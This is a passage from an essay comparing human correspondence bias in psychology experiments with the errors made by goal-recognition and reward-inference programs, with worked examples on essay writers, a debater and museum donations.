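Another approach is to train people to take someone else's point of view. In *Perspective Taking Reduces the Fundamental Attribution Error*, Hooper, Erdogan and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned participants to receive this training or no training. The participants then watched an actor read an essay for or against capital punishment and estimated the actor's attitude. The trained participants showed significantly less bias.

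Because the other group did nothing beforehand, any thoughtful exercise might have had the same effect. Gomide, Perez and Pessoa (2024) addressed this in *Perspective taking reduces the correspondence bias* by giving their control groups a general knowledge questionnaire. They had 81 participants in four groups, two of which received a short training. The essays were about meritocracy and were supposedly written by a candidate in a selection process. Training again reduced the bias.

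Two studies with the same result are encouraging, but the second was small and both measured the effect on a single task. The results also seem at odds with older ones. Being in the actor's position did not help Jones and Harris's readers, and expecting to be in it made Gilbert and colleagues' listeners worse. The training may work because it makes people practise switching between points of view, or because it takes up less of their attention than expecting to give a speech does.

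A lower bias score on this kind of task doesn't always mean better judgment. Someone trained to infer nothing from an assigned essay would get a perfect score but would be ignoring some weak evidence about the writer's views.

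## Where the comparison between people and machines fails

An assigned essay is strong evidence of what its writer was trying to do, but weak evidence of what the writer believes. A student who defends Castro because the exam question requires it does have the goal of defending him, so a goal recogniser that reported this would be right. Jones and Harris instead asked their readers to judge the student's opinion. The readers could therefore mistake the assigned position for the student's own, an error the program could not make because it reports only the goal.

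### Traits, goals and rewards

The human experiments mostly concern lasting attitudes, traits and abilities. Programs infer either a present goal or a reward function, and the three differ in how far an observer can safely carry them:

| What the observer infers | Example | Where the observer expects it to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude or trait | The student supports Castro | In most situations, often for years |
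| Goal | The student is trying to write a pro-Castro essay | Until the essay is finished |
| Reward function | Defending Castro is worth 3 units to the student | Wherever someone uses the program |

A correct goal becomes a mistake when someone carries it into a setting without the pressure that produced it. Suppose a debater has no opinion of Castro. Her coach has often told her to defend him, and she has done so 95% of the time. Let *c* be how much she values defending Castro and *t* how much she values obeying the coach. With β at 1, her log odds of defending him in these debates are *c* + *t*, which must equal the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. Three programs would make different things of this record:

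| Program | Conclusion | Predicted chance that she defends Castro at dinner, with no coach |
|---|---|---|
| Goal recogniser | She is trying to defend Castro in this debate | None |
| Reward program with *c* only | *c* is about 2.9 | 95% |
| Reward program with *c* and *t*, and the same prior for both | *c* and *t* are each just under 1.5 | 81% |

The correct prediction is 50%. The program with both terms has the coach's order in its model but still predicts that she will defend Castro at dinner, because its data include only what she said under the order to defend him. If the data also showed her attacking Castro 95% of the time when told to attack him, *t* − *c* would also equal 2.9, so *c* would have to be zero and the program would correctly predict 50%.

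The step from a goal to something lasting is also where the comparison with people is strongest. The psychologist Glenn Reeder proposed that when people think an act is intentional, they look for the actor's motive and use it to judge the actor's traits. *Finding Meaning in Others' Intentions* (Molden, 2009), a commentary on Reeder's model, explains that the model separates hard constraints, which nobody can resist, from soft ones, which people can. The difficulty of a task is a hard constraint, and the wish to make a good impression is a soft one.

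A coach's instruction is presumably soft too, so on this account observers treat the speech as intentional and ask what the debater wanted from it. They have reason to think she admires Castro if they decide she wanted to win the audience over to him, but not if they decide she wanted to please the coach.

The same act can serve many goals. In Molden's example, Adam compliments Emily. He may be cheering up a friend or trying to start an affair, and an observer has to know something about Adam and the occasion to tell which.

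Molden doubts that people sort acts neatly into intentional and unintentional, and thinks they see intention as a matter of degree. Psychologists also disagree about how people judge intention. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) describes one view that people are inclined to label any behaviour intentional, and another that they weigh the context and the actor's state of mind.

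People may have a safeguard that reward functions lack. Molden suggests that observers may not attach goals to a person as firmly as they attach traits, because goals can be fleeting. He compares this to a finding by Donal Carlston and John Skowronski. If someone tells you that Jane spent the whole weekend watching television, you will think Jane is lazy, but you will also think the speaker is slightly lazy, just because you thought of laziness while listening to them. Observers may link inferred goals to people only in this second, weaker way, so that the goals affect lasting impressions mainly through the traits they suggest.

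Molden offers this as something to test, but other evidence suggests that people don't attribute all behaviour to traits. Kruse (2022), in *Spontaneous State Inferences*, argues from three series of experiments that people infer mental states from behaviour at least as much as they infer personality. A reward function, by contrast, has no separate way to represent a mental state that has passed.

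The contrast between goals and traits also disappears once someone stores the inferred goals. Suppose the goal recogniser that wrongly predicted the driver would go to the stadium saves its prediction every morning, and another program uses the saved list to choose advertisements. That program will treat her as a football fan. The system as a whole has then inferred a lasting trait, although no part of it was built to do so.

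### One unknown or several

A standard reward-inference program attributes behaviour to rewards because the reward is the only thing its designers left open. People have many more explanations available. Lillard (1997), in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, lists some for a woman who is jiggling her leg:

- She is a nervous person.
- She wants to lose weight and thinks that jiggling will help.
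- She is about to give a speech.
- Her mother-in-law is making her nervous.
- God gave her Parkinson's disease so that she would speak up for others who have it.
- She has just had three cups of coffee.

Lillard adds that some people would blame the planets. A program that could adjust only the reward would have to infer that she values jiggling her leg. Its possible explanations would not include the coffee, because nothing in its model could represent it.

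In 1931, the psychologist Kurt Lewin complained that his colleagues explained behaviour as Aristotle had explained falling objects, by a property of the thing that moves. Gilbert and Malone trace the subject back to this complaint. Reward inference is slightly less crude because it models the surroundings, but it attributes anything that this model fails to explain to the actor.

The Duke students knew about the exam question and could have given both assigned writers the same score. A reminder might have helped them, but it can't help a program that has no term for the exam question, so the program's designers have to change the model.

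Psychologists have often restricted people in a similar way, but I don't think this is a strong reply. Although Jones and Harris's attitude scale, for example, gave readers nowhere to write that the exam question explained the essay, it didn't force them to attribute different opinions to the two assigned writers.

A better reply is that many newer programs have more than one unknown. Rane and colleagues' program can attribute Alice's choice either to a preference for fast food or to her not knowing about the way through to the bakery. A program with several possible explanations can give one of them too much weight, as the program with both *c* and *t* did. The human experiments are therefore a better guide to these programs than to those with only one unknown.

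Even for people, "the situation" is a less definite explanation than it sounds. Gilbert and Malone criticise studies that asked participants how far an act was due to the person or to the situation. Their objection, which resembles Sabini's, is that every act depends on both. They compare the question to asking whether a golf ball crossed the green because it was round or because someone hit it.

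The museum equation has the same ambiguity. If we add 1 to the pressure *s* and subtract 1 from every visitor's generosity *d*, the equation predicts the same donations. The amount of a gift that is "due to" the guide therefore depends on where we set zero on each scale. A better question is whether the visitor would give with the guide out of the room, because the answer doesn't depend on that choice.

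### Which way the errors run

In the classic experiments, people err towards inferring a disposition that matches the act. A program with a false assumption can err in either direction, or the assumption may make no difference.

Over many visits to the museum, a program counts each unit of pressure it misses as a unit of generosity. It also subtracts a unit of generosity for each unit of pressure it imagines. For a visitor of average generosity, this gives:

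| Real pressure | Pressure the program assumes | Estimated generosity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 |

Only the first row looks like correspondence bias. In the last row, the visitor gives half the time without any encouragement, yet the program concludes that the visitor is very mean.

But designers' mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across such a table. It is easier to leave out a pressure than to invent one, and leaving one out means assuming that *s* is 0. Most people do what a strong pressure pushes them to do. After one visit, a program that leaves out the guide's plea overestimates the generosity of the many who give and does not account for how unusual it is to refuse. Averaged over everyone, its estimates of generosity are about 0.35 too high. So for pressures that designers overlook, it is reasonable to guess that a program will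 err in the same direction as people.

The comparison holds less well when a program overlooks limits on a person's options. A program that assumes the person had options they didn't have can infer the opposite of what they wanted, as it did with the shopper who took the fresher of two packs of peanuts.

The direction of the error is also less fixed in people. Gilbert and Malone cite a 1973 study by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, which showed that children may give a reward too much credit for their decision to play with a toy, and so underestimate how much they like it. They also point out that newspaper readers are surprised when identical twins raised apart share habits and beliefs, partly because people overestimate what an upbringing can do. The twin case is only loosely relevant, because an upbringing shapes dispositions over years, while a guide's plea affects a single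 act.

### Differences between cultures

Most of the classic experiments used American students. In 1984, Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindu Indians explained other people's bad behaviour. One American, for example, said that a colleague had passed off the participant's ideas as his own because the colleague was selfish. The Goethe-Institut gives these figures:

| | Explanations citing the wrongdoer's personality | Explanations citing the context |
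|---|---|---|
| Americans | 45% | 15% |
| Indians | 15% | 32% |

The Americans cited personality three times as often as context, while the Indians cited context about twice as often as personality. 40% of the Americans' explanations and 53% of the Indians' fell into neither category.

The American figure differs greatly from that in Malle and colleagues' studies of North Americans, where only 5% of explanations mentioned a trait. The two don't necessarily conflict. Miller's participants were explaining wrongdoing, which invites comments on character, and the researchers may have defined personality more broadly. But the gap is a reason not to treat either number as the rate at which Americans explain behaviour by character.

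Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, tested for the difference in three other ways. American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events, but not of physical ones. In explaining the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's character and Chinese-language newspapers put more on the circumstances. In a survey about recent murders, Chinese and American respondents weighed the two kinds of cause differently and differed on whether a change in the situation might have prevented the killing.

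The contrast with physical events suggests that the groups differ in their theories of people, rather than in how they see causes in general. The newspaper study matters because a language model could learn either habit, depending on which newspapers it was trained on.

*Causal Attribution Across Cultures* (Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan, 1999) reviewed the evidence and found that people in many cultures, including those of East Asia, think in terms of dispositions, although East Asians see dispositions as easier to change. The main difference is that East Asians believe more strongly in the power of context, so they are more likely than Westerners to avoid correspondence bias when the constraint on the actor is easy to notice.

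The essay experiments outside the United States partly fit this account, since they found the bias in collectivist cultures too. Nalipay's Filipino readers made no allowance for the assignment. One would expect people who believe strongly in context to make some, but the Philippines is not in East Asia.

Explaining an act by its circumstances doesn't necessarily make people more lenient, either. According to *Not That Important Why You Did It*, people in cultures that emphasise ties to others explain behaviour more by situations, yet studies have found that they blame offenders more and punish them more severely. The proposed explanation is that the cause of an act matters less to their verdict.

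Lillard's examples differ more from the American pattern. The Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard lived among in the 1920s, attributed some behaviour to witchcraft that Americans would attribute to the person. The Ilongot of the Philippines took little interest in what goes on inside a person and paid more attention to social relations. An experiment that offers only "the person" and "the situation" as answers would miss much of this.

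We can still keep part of the comparison with machines. Choi and colleagues' account can easily be written in terms of the museum equation. Observers in both places think that visitors differ in generosity, but East Asian observers expect the guide to have more effect, so they give *s* a higher value. A program can use any value of *s*, so for both people and programs we can ask which error follows from which value. But we can't treat "the human error rate" as a single standard for programs to match or beat.

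### Observers with something at stake

Motivation also affects how people judge one another. Gilbert and Malone think observers sometimes fail to correct a first impression because they don't care enough to make the effort, and Molden makes a similar point about combining several pieces of information. A program might fail to make such a correction because it runs out of time, but not because it loses interest.

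Some psychologists have argued that a tendency to explain behaviour by disposition is useful. Walker and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone waiting for an important phone call who keeps feeling the phone vibrate when it hasn't. Suppose checking causes 1 unit of annoyance and missing the call causes 50. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real call is above 2%. If the chance is 5%, 95% of checks will be false alarms, but checking is still worthwhile.

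The example is a good defence of checking the phone but a weaker one of the judgments in the essay experiments. Someone can reach for a phone without believing that it rang. The Castro readers were estimating what the writer thought, not deciding whether to trust or avoid him, and they had nothing to gain by erring in one direction. The argument works only if habits that people form when something is at stake carry over to judgments where nothing is.

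A well-designed program calculates a probability and then decides what to do about it, but its users may not keep these steps separate. If a shop sets its security system to raise an alarm at a 5% chance of theft, most alarms will concern honest customers. Although the threshold is sensible, a guard who takes each alarm to mean "this person came here to steal" will usually be wrong about the person's goal.

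Self-interest is another motive that a reward-inference program lacks. In *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence*, participants imagined a car accident in good or bad conditions, with either themselves or a stranger driving. The conditions affected how much they blamed the circumstances only when they imagined themselves driving. Yet neither the conditions nor who was driving significantly affected how much they blamed the driver's character. This blame depended more on how prone each participant was to overlook situations in general. A second study, a mock civil trial with 212 people, further supported this.

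Differences between people affect whether a group repeats its members' errors. On a jury judging a driver, some members will neglect the road conditions and others won't, and they can argue about it. Twelve copies of the same program with the same inputs will usually make the same mistake, so consulting more copies doesn't protect against it.

### How often the error happens

Even if the human and machine errors matched perfectly, that wouldn't show how often to expect either. Gilbert and Malone's warning about experiments built on surprising situations applies here. Lee Ross had made a similar point in 1977, arguing that no one would have learned anything new from the field's most famous experiments if everyone had already known how strongly an authority or a polite request can influence people.

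To see how much this selection could matter, suppose that people have no overall bias about situations. Across everyday life, they overestimate the pressure on others as often as they underestimate it, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the museum scale. If a psychologist studies only the tenth of situations where people underestimate the pressure most, the average underestimate will be 1.75. The experiments would all replicate, but the conclusion that people generally underestimate the pressure of situations would be false.

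Nobody knows whether daily life is like this. In 1995, Gilbert and Malone wrote that no one had done the survey research needed to show how accurately people judge the power of ordinary situations. Lillard called for studies that count how often people in different cultures use each kind of explanation.

The acts in the experiments are also unrepresentative. Malle and Holbrook (2012) point out that researchers who study how people infer traits or goals usually pretest their descriptions of behaviour heavily and keep those that lead most people to the intended inference. This is a sensible way to study how an inference works, but researchers can't use it to estimate how often people would make that inference from the untidy behaviour they normally see.

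Machine experiments also use cases chosen by researchers, so they don't show how often errors occur in practice. Rane and colleagues built mazes in which an actor's ignorance would mislead a program. Freedman and colleagues tested equal numbers of cases from each of their five classes of wrong choice set and found an average regret of 0.46 over all the cases. No one has measured how common each class is in practice, but if the most dangerous class made up only 1% of real cases and the next worst 4%, the average would be 0.03, about a fifteenth as large.

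Gilbert and Malone say their warning does not criticize experiments, which can establish that an error is possible and what produces it. That is enough to decide which mistakes to test a program for, but deciding whether the program is safe to use also requires knowing how often it makes them. This is easy to measure for goal recognition. For example, a navigation program can compare each destination it predicted with the place where the car stopped. An inferred reward function is as hard to check as a student's opinion of Castro, because there is a record of what the person did but usually none of what the person would have done under different pressures.
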